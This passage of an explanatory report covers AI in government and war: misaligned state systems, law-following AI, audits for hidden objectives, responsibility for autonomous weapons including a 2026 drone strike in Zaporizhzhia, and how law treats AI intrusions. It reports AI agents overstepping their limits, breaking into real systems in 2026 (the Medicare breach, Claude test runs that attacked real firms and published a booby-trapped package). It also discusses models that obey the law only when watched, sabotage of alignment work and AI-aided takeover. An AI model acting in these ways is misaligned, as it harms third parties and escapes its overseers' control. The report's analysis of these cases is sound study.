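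AI can also help the institutions that check a government. A parliamentary committee with a few staff could have AI agents read every contract a ministry signs, and an audit office could compare millions of payments instead of a sample. Davidson suggests that every citizen could have an AI that represents their political interests. These tools work only if the government hands over the records. A court that uses AI to rule against a coup within an hour still needs somebody to enforce the ruling.

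### Misaligned systems with state authority

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a treasury trains a debt-recovery agent by rewarding it for the money it collects. The agent may learn to pursue people who are unlikely to appeal. If the treasury later lets it draft the rules on appeals, the agent might propose a shorter deadline, because fewer appeals mean more money. Nobody chose the aim of reducing appeals, and the agent could pursue it without malice or a desire for political power.

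The argument for catastrophe goes further:

1. Governments will give AI systems authority over money, records, security forces and other AI systems.
2. Some of these systems will pursue aims that neither voters nor officials chose.
3. People will notice too late, or be unable to take the authority back.

The first premise holds only on a small scale so far. Albania's "minister" Diella has no documented power to award a contract, and most of the military systems described earlier recommend targets to people. But governments have a strong incentive to delegate more, especially when their rivals are moving faster.

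The second premise has direct evidence from 2026, when several AI agents exceeded their authority during ordinary tasks or tests. Those agents mostly seem to have pursued their assigned task by forbidden means. Such behavior is worrying in a system that can order arrests, but it is weak evidence that the system would try to keep power permanently. Davidson also doubts that mild misalignment would last long, because governments and companies would ask AI systems to help correct it. Those systems would either make real progress or deliberately sabotage the work, and sabotage would be a much more serious problem.

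The third premise is the hardest to test in advance. Faults in a government system could be harder to detect because its instructions look official and its records may be classified. The system could also be hard to stop once the government depends on it. If an agent pays ten million pensions a month and the department has dismissed the staff who used to do it, switching the agent off stops the pensions. A government can avoid this by keeping a simpler backup system and enough people who know how to run it, and by testing both once or twice a year.

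Separate AI systems could also monitor each other. Banks already rely on their fraud software to catch mistakes in their payment software. Such monitoring protects a government less if the treasury and the audit office use the same model, because the audit office's copy may miss the same mistakes that the treasury's copy makes.

An attempted coup could lead to this third outcome. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to take over a country would make it easy for a misaligned system to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI with force, and could not easily bring in other people to control it while keeping the plot secret. This should make a sensible plotter hesitate, but many past plotters have overestimated their control over their allies.

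### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that governments use only AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders. Such an agent would also refuse to use illegal means for a lawful purpose. If an official told it to find out who leaked a document, it could search the office's own files where the law allows, but it would not hack a journalist's phone.

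They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would get its boss into trouble. It would hack the phone if it were sure nobody would find out. Human officials can behave this way too, but they at least fear going to prison themselves.

In one of their examples, a prisoner needs daily medicine to save his sight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. In the United States the prisoner could sue a human warden for damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the state could be immune and the agent deceived the staff. Even a successful lawsuit would not restore his sight, but he would have kept it if the agent had refused to forge the note. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a Cambridge workshop in August 2025. *Proceedings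 of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few of them disputed that lawsuits and prosecutions will deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials.

A government could enforce the requirement by testing agents before giving them sensitive jobs, or by letting courts cancel decisions made by agents that fail the standard. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest computer chips that would run only certified agents.

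*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's legal basis and technical limits. A model may follow the law in tests and break it when it judges that nobody is watching, so a good test score is incomplete evidence that it will follow the law in use. Whoever controls the model can also retrain it after it passes. Plotters might not even need a model that would knowingly break the law, because they could divide a coup into tasks that look lawful separately. One agent could compile the home addresses of members of parliament, another could book buses, and a third could draft an emergency decree. To recognise the plan, an agent would have to know what the others were doing, and giving one system that much information creates a new danger.

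### Who would interpret the law?

Suppose a president who has just lost an election declares an emergency and orders the government's AI agents to cancel the transfer of power. The president's lawyers have written an opinion that the order is lawful. Whether a law-following agent obeys depends on whose interpretation of the law it must accept.

| Interpreter | What the agent does | Main weakness |
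|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | It reads the constitution and probably refuses. | In another case it might act on a theory that no court would accept. |
| The president's lawyers | It obeys. | The person who gives the order also controls the answer. |
| A court, as the agent predicts it would rule | It refuses if it expects the court to find the order unlawful. | Many questions about presidential power never reach a court. |
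| A judge who has actually ruled | It waits for the ruling. | Rulings take time, and one judge could change the behaviour of every agent at once. |

O'Keefe and colleagues find the predicted ruling the more appealing starting point because it ties the agent to a human authority. They would forbid an agent to conclude that an act is lawful because it could hide the evidence, bribe a judge or persuade the president to grant a pardon. To limit the power of individual judges, they suggest that a panel drawn at random from around the country hear disputes about the law that binds these agents. They leave open whether American law would let Congress require agents to reject the president's interpretation.

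Agents would often have to interpret the law, because obviously unlawful orders are rare and most troubling ones are "in shades of gray", according to a Lawfare article. Developers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow a law's exact words or its purpose, as the Cambridge workshop noted. A human official can hesitate over such a case and consult others. If every agent in the country ran the same model, they would all resolve it the same way at once.

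A would-be dictator may also be able to change the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The police had arrested many of the Communist deputies or forced them into hiding, so an AI agent could have had grounds to reject the vote. But an agent that accepted it would have carried out years of Nazi legislation. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses having AI systems follow international human rights law where national law violates it. It also warns that letting AI choose which laws to obey could erode the rule of law.

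People sometimes refuse orders that are lawful but wrong. *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver, 2026) describes a contradiction in the professional code of American officers, which demands that they obey elected leaders but also that they disobey unethical orders. An AI agent that only followed the law would obey every lawful order, even an unethical one. This would respect the voters who chose the leaders, but citizens would lose the protection that human refusal has sometimes given them.

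A short list of absolute refusals may therefore be more useful against coups than a duty to obey every law. It could forbid agents from detaining legislators, attacking unarmed crowds or helping anyone ignore a final court judgment. Agents would still have to recognise these situations, and the list would do little against a slow abuse of power. But developers could test compliance with it much more thoroughly than obedience to a whole legal system.

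### Spreading access, auditing and keeping decisions for people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to share their strongest capabilities with several institutions, so that no small group has sole access to them. For example, a parliament and a supreme court could get the same models as the president's office. But a model that can find weaknesses in a government's computers would also be useful to criminals. Sharing such models with a few institutions that have opposing interests is safer than publishing them, but someone has to choose the institutions.

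Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. Governments should therefore give auditors more access than an ordinary customer has. However, the researchers planted this aim for a test, and a spy agency might hide one better. An audit of one version of a model is also weak evidence about the next, so each update to a military system needs its own check.

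Governments could also reserve some decisions for people, such as using force against citizens, declaring an emergency, postponing an election and changing whom the AI agents obey. Several people from different institutions should have to agree to each decision, because a ruler can easily obtain one person's approval. These people would also need their own sources of information. If they all relied on the president's AI and it falsely reported that a peaceful crowd was armed, requiring five approvals instead of one would make little difference.

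Reserving a decision for particular people protects citizens only if the state cannot act on it without them. A law might require a general's consent before drones fire on a crowd, but a president who can launch the drones without the general can ignore the law. Armies could prevent this by building weapons that need codes from several officers, or by keeping human crews for any force stationed near the capital. Both measures would slow the army down in a real emergency and cost more than full automation, but they would let officers and crews refuse an order, as the Alpha unit did.

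## Who answers for harm when a machine made the decision?

Officers can refuse an unlawful order, and they can go to prison for obeying one. A drone can't be imprisoned, so when it kills the wrong people, either a person or an organisation takes the blame, or nobody does. Some philosophers expect that sometimes nobody will, and conclude that armies shouldn't use weapons that choose their own targets. Even victims who know who was at fault may find no court that will hear the case, or may win and never receive any money.

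### The responsibility-gap argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to blame when a machine that learns causes harm. We usually blame a driver for running someone over. If the brakes failed without warning, the driver had no control over the car, so we ask whether the manufacturer or a mechanic made a mistake. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so its user can't fully control it and its maker can't predict it. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

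Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender, and asked whom we should try for the crime. With Matthias's point included, the argument has five steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The designers of a weapon that learns cannot foresee all its choices, and the officer who launches it cannot control them.
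3. The weapon cannot take the blame, because nobody can punish a machine.
4. Nobody would therefore be to blame for some of the killings.
5. An army fights justly only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths it causes, so it would be wrong to use such weapons.

An officer who launches an unpredictable weapon near civilians still controls whether, where and when to launch it, so the claim that officers lack control is the easiest to challenge. The officer may not know whom the weapon will kill, but we blame a person who releases a tiger in a crowded market even though they don't know whom it will attack.

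This reply becomes weaker as weapons become more reliable. Suppose an autonomous weapon has made one wrongful attack in 100,000 flights, and on its next flight it kills a farmer. Launching it may have been safer than firing ordinary artillery, so it would be harsh to call the officer who launched it reckless. The farmer's death then looks much like one caused by a shell with a hidden manufacturing fault, a terrible accident that nobody deserves punishment for. If having nobody to blame makes the autonomous weapon unethical, it should count against artillery too.

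*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects instead that Sparrow's weapon is an incoherent idea, because either it really makes decisions and is responsible for them, or its behaviour comes from the decisions of people, who are then responsible. Sparrow can answer with his comparison to child soldiers, who choose whom to shoot but are too young to take full responsibility. But the comparison also helps his critics, because most of us would readily blame the commander who gave a child a rifle.

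An army can delete or retrain a model, but that is closer to repair than to punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should aim to build military robots that respond to moral criticism and blame, so that punishing them would make sense. Even if they succeeded, a bereaved family might feel that punishing the robot did not achieve what punishment is for.

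### Assigning responsibility in advance

A government could decide in advance who will answer for harm a machine causes. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone who accepts a prestigious post also agree to answer for whatever the machine does, even with no other causal link to it. Ministers already take responsibility in a similar way when they resign over mistakes they knew nothing about.

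It seems fair to make someone resign or pay compensation under such an agreement, but not to send them to prison. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow, who accepts that we could insist on blaming the officer, but only by sometimes punishing people for "actions over which they had no control". A senior official might also sign the agreement and then blame a junior one, just as the person nearest an accident often gets blamed.

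Armies already divide responsibility among many people, and Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command can also divide responsibility for autonomous weapons. One officer sets the requirements, others test the weapon and approve it, and another decides where to use it. Each can answer for their own part. This requires records of who approved what and which faults they knew about, since otherwise each can blame the others.

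Organisations also answer for harm that none of their members intended. Companies pay damages for accidents, and Australia refunded Robodebt's victims before any inquiry had found an official corrupt. Victims get money this way, but they may also want an explanation or a trial. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) therefore distinguish several responsibility gaps. In their terms, a state that pays compensation but keeps its software secret leaves a gap in public accountability, because citizens cannot find out what went wrong.

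Matthias later put more weight on the power of big companies and the rich. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### The rules for attacks in war

International humanitarian law has three main rules on attacks, and all of them apply whatever weapon an army uses.

*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military objective if, for example, an army refuels its vehicles there and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage.

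*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. No formula exists for weighing one against the other. Destroying a petrol station that supplies an army might be lawful at three in the morning, when the forecourt is empty, but unlawful during the evening rush.

*Precautions* are the steps attackers must take to protect civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and times that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other rules.

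Nobody can call off a drone that has no radio link, or an artillery shell after it is fired. But a shell falls near the coordinates that the crew chose, while an autonomous drone may select its target from everything it finds in an area. However, a drone can observe the area before it strikes, and Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* reports that some experts would even require AI in future weapons for this reason. Their argument is persuasive only if the software checks for bystanders and turns the drone away when it detects them.

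### What was autonomous in Zaporizhzhia?

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

Kramer, who investigated the attack for *The New York Times*, interviewed Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team. They said that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. The drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching them.

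Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes the operators as having "selected a target category, not a victim". On Kramer's account, they selected much more than a category, because they sent explosives to one station in an inhabited city. The software only had to choose something to hit there. Bad steering, rather than a bad choice of target, also seems to have been the immediate cause of the three deaths, and a human pilot could have hit the same wall.

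The evidence that the drone flew itself, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), is good but incomplete. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so they could examine its terrain images and the code that listed its targets.

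However, the investigators were all on one side of the war, and the two wrecks officials showed reporters came from other drones. A court would want independent experts to examine the computer from the fatal drone, which may be difficult in later cases. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that a captured drone of the same type had a circuit designed to blow it up when somebody opened the cover.

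### Who could face a claim?

| Defendant | Possible claim | Where | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Attacking a civilian object, a war crime | Ukrainian criminal court, or the International Criminal Court (ICC) after an arrest | The programmed route and proof of who loaded it |
| Commander | Ordering that crime, or failing to prevent or punish it | The same courts | Orders, test results and reports of earlier strikes |
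| Software developer | Knowingly contributing to the crime | The same courts | Training data and messages about intended targets |
| Chip maker | Negligence | Civil court, probably in the United States | Sales records and warnings about resellers |
| Russian state | Compensation for an unlawful attack | Ukrainian civil court or an international claims body | Proof that the drone was Russian and the station civilian |

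A prosecutor may be able to charge the operator with a war crime without answering Castellanos-Jankiewicz's question of who intended the three deaths. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the ICC, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at a civilian object, whether or not anybody dies. The prosecutor would need to prove that the operator aimed at the petrol station and knew it was civilian. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. A defence lawyer would look for evidence that Ukrainian forces refuelled at this station.

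In 2024, ICC judges set a partial precedent by issuing arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, partly for directing attacks at civilian objects. Identifying the people who launched one small drone will be harder, especially because it sent no radio signals that might have led investigators to a unit. The terrain images in its computer might at least show where its route began.

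The case against the operator would be much weaker if they had aimed at a lawful target, such as a barracks, and the software had attacked a bus instead. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires a person to mean to cause a consequence or to know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In *Lubanga* in 2014, the ICC's appeal judges read the quoted words as requiring virtual certainty. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is therefore not usually enough.

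A small risk can become a near certainty when an army takes it repeatedly. Suppose tests show that one flight in ten ends in an attack on civilians, and a commander orders 50 flights at military targets. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is about 99.5 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew the campaign as a whole would kill civilians. The defence would reply that the commander expected each individual attack to hit a lawful target, and it is unclear which side would win.

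Other courts may accept recklessness. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that makes it a grave breach to "wilfully" attack civilians and cause death or serious injury. In a 2003 case against Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness. Prosecutors in Ukraine could rely on that reading. Ukrainian courts can also try defendants in their absence, which the ICC cannot do.

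**The commander.** A commander who ordered an attack on a civilian petrol station is in the same legal position as the operator. Article 28 makes commanders who gave no such order responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than Article 30 sets.

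Article 28 still requires that somebody in those forces committed a crime. If the operator chose a lawful target in good faith and only the software failed, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore thinks a commander is unlikely to face prosecution when a weapon kills unforeseeably with nobody watching. That is probably right for a first accident. But Ukraine says Russia has tested these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so by the autumn a commander could hardly have called such a crash unforeseeable.

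The International Criminal Court can convict people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group, knowing that the group intends to commit it. A developer who trained software to find propane tanks, knowing that the army would use it to attack civilian petrol stations, might be convicted on this basis. The training alone would not prove that the developer knew this, because armies also store propane.

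Developers may leave evidence with the companies whose tools they use. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that a Russian group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm of kamikaze drones. No public evidence links that group to the July attack, but records of such a project could show a court which targets the developers intended.

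**The chip maker.** Nvidia told Kramer that the Jetson Orin is a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups, and that it does not sell the computer in Russia. It can't track each unit after resellers buy it. Selling a general-purpose computer that costs a few hundred dollars is very different from helping to commit a war crime, so a criminal case looks hopeless without evidence that someone at the company knew of the plan.

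A negligence claim is more plausible, though still difficult. The Insider notes that Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer made in March 2025 in a Russian cruise missile, long after Western countries had restricted such exports. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and a distributor in Texas, alleging they had ignored signs that their chips were reaching Russian weapons makers. A Zaporizhzhia family suing Nvidia would have to show which reseller supplied the computer and what warnings Nvidia had about it. Product liability law raises further questions about defective software.

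Under a rule the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. Nobody has to find a guilty individual first, so the responsibility gap largely disappears. Russian forces launched the drone, and its software was part of their equipment, so the Russian state is responsible for the attack. If the station was civilian, the attack broke the rule of distinction. If it was a lawful target, Russia could still have failed to take feasible precautions. Under Additional Protocol I, a state that breaks these rules must pay compensation if the case demands it.

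This is the strongest legal claim, but few courts can hear it. The European Court of Human Rights cannot rule on Russian actions after 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears cases only between states that have consented, and Russia has not consented to a general case about attacks on civilians. The families can submit a claim to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. In December 2025, 35 states and the European Union signed a convention to create a commission that would decide how much each claimant should get, but neither body can make Russia pay.

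### Why victims may still get nothing

Courts in one country usually cannot hear claims about what another country's army did. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italian courts had to respect Germany's immunity even in cases about Nazi war crimes. Ukraine's Supreme Court refused in 2022 to give Russia immunity for war damage, so the Zaporizhzhia families could probably win in Ukrainian courts. They would then need to find Russian assets to collect from, but most Russian state property abroad is separately protected from seizure.

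Suing a state in its own courts avoids that immunity, but other immunities still apply. American law lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence, but not for harm from the armed forces' combat activities in wartime. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of the people killed sued both the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). In 1996 the United States agreed to pay US$61.8 million for the Iranian victims' families, but only to settle a case that Iran had brought at the ICJ. Families without a government willing to take up their case would have received nothing from such a settlement.

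Military contractors have a further defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a US Supreme Court case about a Marine who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. A manufacturer can avoid liability for a dangerous design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This defence may be weaker for the maker of a learning system, because no specification fully describes how a trained model will behave. A victim could argue that the government never approved the behaviour that caused the harm.

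Military contractors do sometimes lose lawsuits over harm to civilians. In November 2024, a Virginia jury ordered CACI, which had supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib prison, to pay US$42 million to three Iraqis over abuse there, 16 years after the case began. The three men could describe what people had done to them, but the family of someone killed by an autonomous drone would need sensor recordings, software versions and test results, all of which the defendant holds.

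Governments can refuse to release such records on security grounds, and companies can call them trade secrets. The families of the children killed in Minab were still waiting for the Pentagon's findings in October 2026, even though that strike used ordinary cruise missiles. A drone that flies without a radio link may leave no record at all, because it transmits no data and then blows itself up. Courts could discourage secrecy by assuming that any records a state withholds would count against it, but they would first need jurisdiction over the case.

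### Should a robot be a legal person?

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, owe money and appear in court in its own name. Companies are legal persons, so a robot wouldn't have to be conscious to become one. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they cause. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

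In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of legal personality fitted them. Human status would give robots rights such as dignity and citizenship, while a company or trust always has people directing it. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

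Joanna Bryson and colleagues warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that owners could use a robot's legal personhood as a liability shield. Suppose a security company registers an armed humanoid guard as a legal person with US$100,000 in its account. The robot shoots a visitor, whose family loses US$2 million in future income. If the robot alone is liable, the family gets at most US$100,000, and the company can register another robot the next day. The robot does not fear losing money or going to prison, so the threat of a lawsuit does not make it more careful. Limiting liability to the robot's account also gives the company less reason to buy a safer robot.

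Limited companies also shield the people behind them from liability, and the law tolerates this because it encourages investment. But directors can still go to prison for their own crimes, and courts sometimes make owners pay when a company is a sham. A robot with its own legal status would need the same safeguards, so that the people behind it could be held liable.

The best argument for legal personhood for robots is that victims could claim from the robot's insurance without proving which human was careless. A legislature can achieve this more simply by making the owner liable and requiring insurance, as many countries do for cars. The state would own a robot used by a ministry or an army, so the law would also have to remove the immunities that let the state refuse to pay.

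Giving robots grand titles could create confusion even if the law stays the same. In *Rule of Law, Corporate Governance and AI Humanoid Robots*, Adewumi (2025) describes how the drinks company Dictador presented a humanoid called Mika as its chief executive in 2023, and argues that humanoids should complement human judgement and never override it. A government that gave a robot real powers along with such a title could try to blame the robot for a bad decision. Albania's decree on Diella avoids this by leaving the prime minister responsible.

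## Can cyber law deal with AI agents and robots that act for a state?

The Albanian prime minister is responsible for Diella, but if the avatar's software broke into a bank's computers while looking for corrupt bidders, the bank would still want to know whether anyone had committed a crime, who would pay for the damage and who should have warned it. Legislators wrote most of the law on these questions with human hackers and ordinary software in mind. AI agents broke into other people's systems several times in 2026, so lawyers can now apply that law to real cases.

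### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a public website with statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without a password. It read parts of the site's internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

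| Date (Canberra time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
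| 15 September | They confirm the flaw. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it. |

OpenAI sent the email 29 days after recording the breach, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures suited malicious attacks but not a new kind of incident like this one.

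The direct harm was small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the data was "not particularly sensitive" and had not been heavily protected, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). But he was worried that the agent had bypassed the protection without anyone asking it to.

### Four intrusions by Claude models

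On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three intrusions among 141,006 test runs. On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth, from January.

In each test, the company had told a Claude model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

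- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs of this test, its written reasoning recognised at some point that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install code. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
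- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic identified the first three intrusions by 24 July. On 27 July it contacted two of the affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusions, but it had not reached the third when it published its report. By September it had notified everyone affected and had given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate. Anthropic does not mention any charges or lawsuits in its accounts.

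### Who intended the break-in?

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Budapest Convention of 2001, the best-established treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to punish intentional access "without right". Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor must prove that a person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised.

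These rules work well when a spy tells an AI agent to break into a ministry, because the agent is the spy's tool. They can also work when software does more than its author wanted. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed thousands of them. He had not meant to do that damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he intended the unauthorised access.

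OpenAI's staff had apparently not intended even that, since they had asked for research on medical spending. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore notes that intention could be hard to prove when a model acts on its own or outside its parameters. The lawyer Blaine Hattie made a similar point in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). An AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge in law. A prosecutor would have to prove that whoever deployed it had both.

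Anthropic's staff ordered the model to break into a fictional company. They thought it could reach only computers set up for the test, so they neither intended nor knew of any unauthorised access. A prosecutor might compare them to someone who shoots at one person, kills another and is still guilty of murder, but the comparison fails because the attack they ordered was lawful.

Convicting a company as a whole is also difficult. The Budapest Convention requires its members to make companies liable when poor supervision lets "a natural person" under their authority commit an offence for their benefit, and an AI agent is not a natural person. Australia's code is broader. It allows intention to be attributed to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, though prosecutors have rarely used this rule. The code also treats a result as intended if the defendant knew it would happen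 in the ordinary course of events. If a company keeps running its agents in the same way, each intrusion it discloses could therefore make the next one harder to excuse.

Albanese said in September that an inquiry would consider criminal charges. By November, OpenAI was not going to face any, according to a *Guardian* report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

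The government has instead agreed to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone intended the break-in. They could ask, for example, why the agent had internet access at all, which Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, considers the obvious question. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

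In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Michael Duffy of Monash University warned that even with the law, it would be difficult to prove fault and to work out which harms were foreseeable. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney expected civil penalties to be more useful, with criminal charges for reckless companies, as in workplace safety law. Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt.

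As described so far, the offence would apply to companies that develop models but not to a ministry that runs one. Suppose a tax office's AI agent is looking for undeclared income, finds a bank's server locked and breaks in. If no official intended the break-in, there is probably no crime. The bank could sue for its losses, and a taxpayer could ask a court to exclude the evidence. A legislature could give the tax office the same duty to take reasonable steps, but fining it would only move public money from one account to another. A duty on the official in charge of the agent would probably deter carelessness better.

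### Whose decision is an automated decision?

Contract law dealt with a similar problem long ago. A railway cannot cancel an online ticket just because no employee agreed to the sale. India's Information Technology Act of 2000 attributes an electronic message to a person if it was sent by a system programmed on their behalf to operate automatically.

UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, updated this approach for AI in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the model law attributes each action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A model law is a template, so it has no force until a country enacts it.

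Suppose a ministry always buys 5,000 batteries and its AI purchasing agent orders 50,000. The ministry cannot escape the contract by saying that no official made the decision. But an optional provision would stop the seller from relying on the order if the ministry could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known this. An order ten times the usual size might well be enough to show that the seller should have known. Contract law is easier to apply to AI agents than criminal law because these rules don't depend on what the software intended.

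A rule like this could also help citizens. The Australian taxpayer in *Pintarich* would have had a much better case if the computer-generated letter about his interest had counted as the tax office's own act.

Official decisions differ from contracts, though, because an agency has only the powers the law gives it. If a ministry's agent grants a residence permit to somebody who doesn't qualify, attributing the decision to the ministry does not make it lawful. Attribution could also make things worse for the people a decision harms. Under a simple version of the rule, each Robodebt demand would have counted as the department's considered decision, even though nobody had looked at the file.

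A fairer rule would hold an agency to an automated promise if the promise was within the agency's legal powers and someone had relied on it in good faith. But to use an automated decision against someone, the agency would still have to show that it had the power to make the decision and had followed a proper process.

### A hacked police robot

Two recent European Union laws apply to the security of robots and the injuries they cause. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to design connected products securely, fix their flaws and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Since September 2026, they must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in a product. Most other duties start in December 2027.

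The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

Suppose a city's police force buys a commercial humanoid in 2028 with a Bluetooth flaw like the one researchers found in Unitree's robots. The manufacturer issues a fix, but the police don't install it for two months. A hacker takes control of the robot and walks it into a cyclist, who breaks a hip and loses €60,000 in wages.

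The hacker has clearly committed a crime, because a person intended the access. But the police may never find the hacker, who may also have no money.

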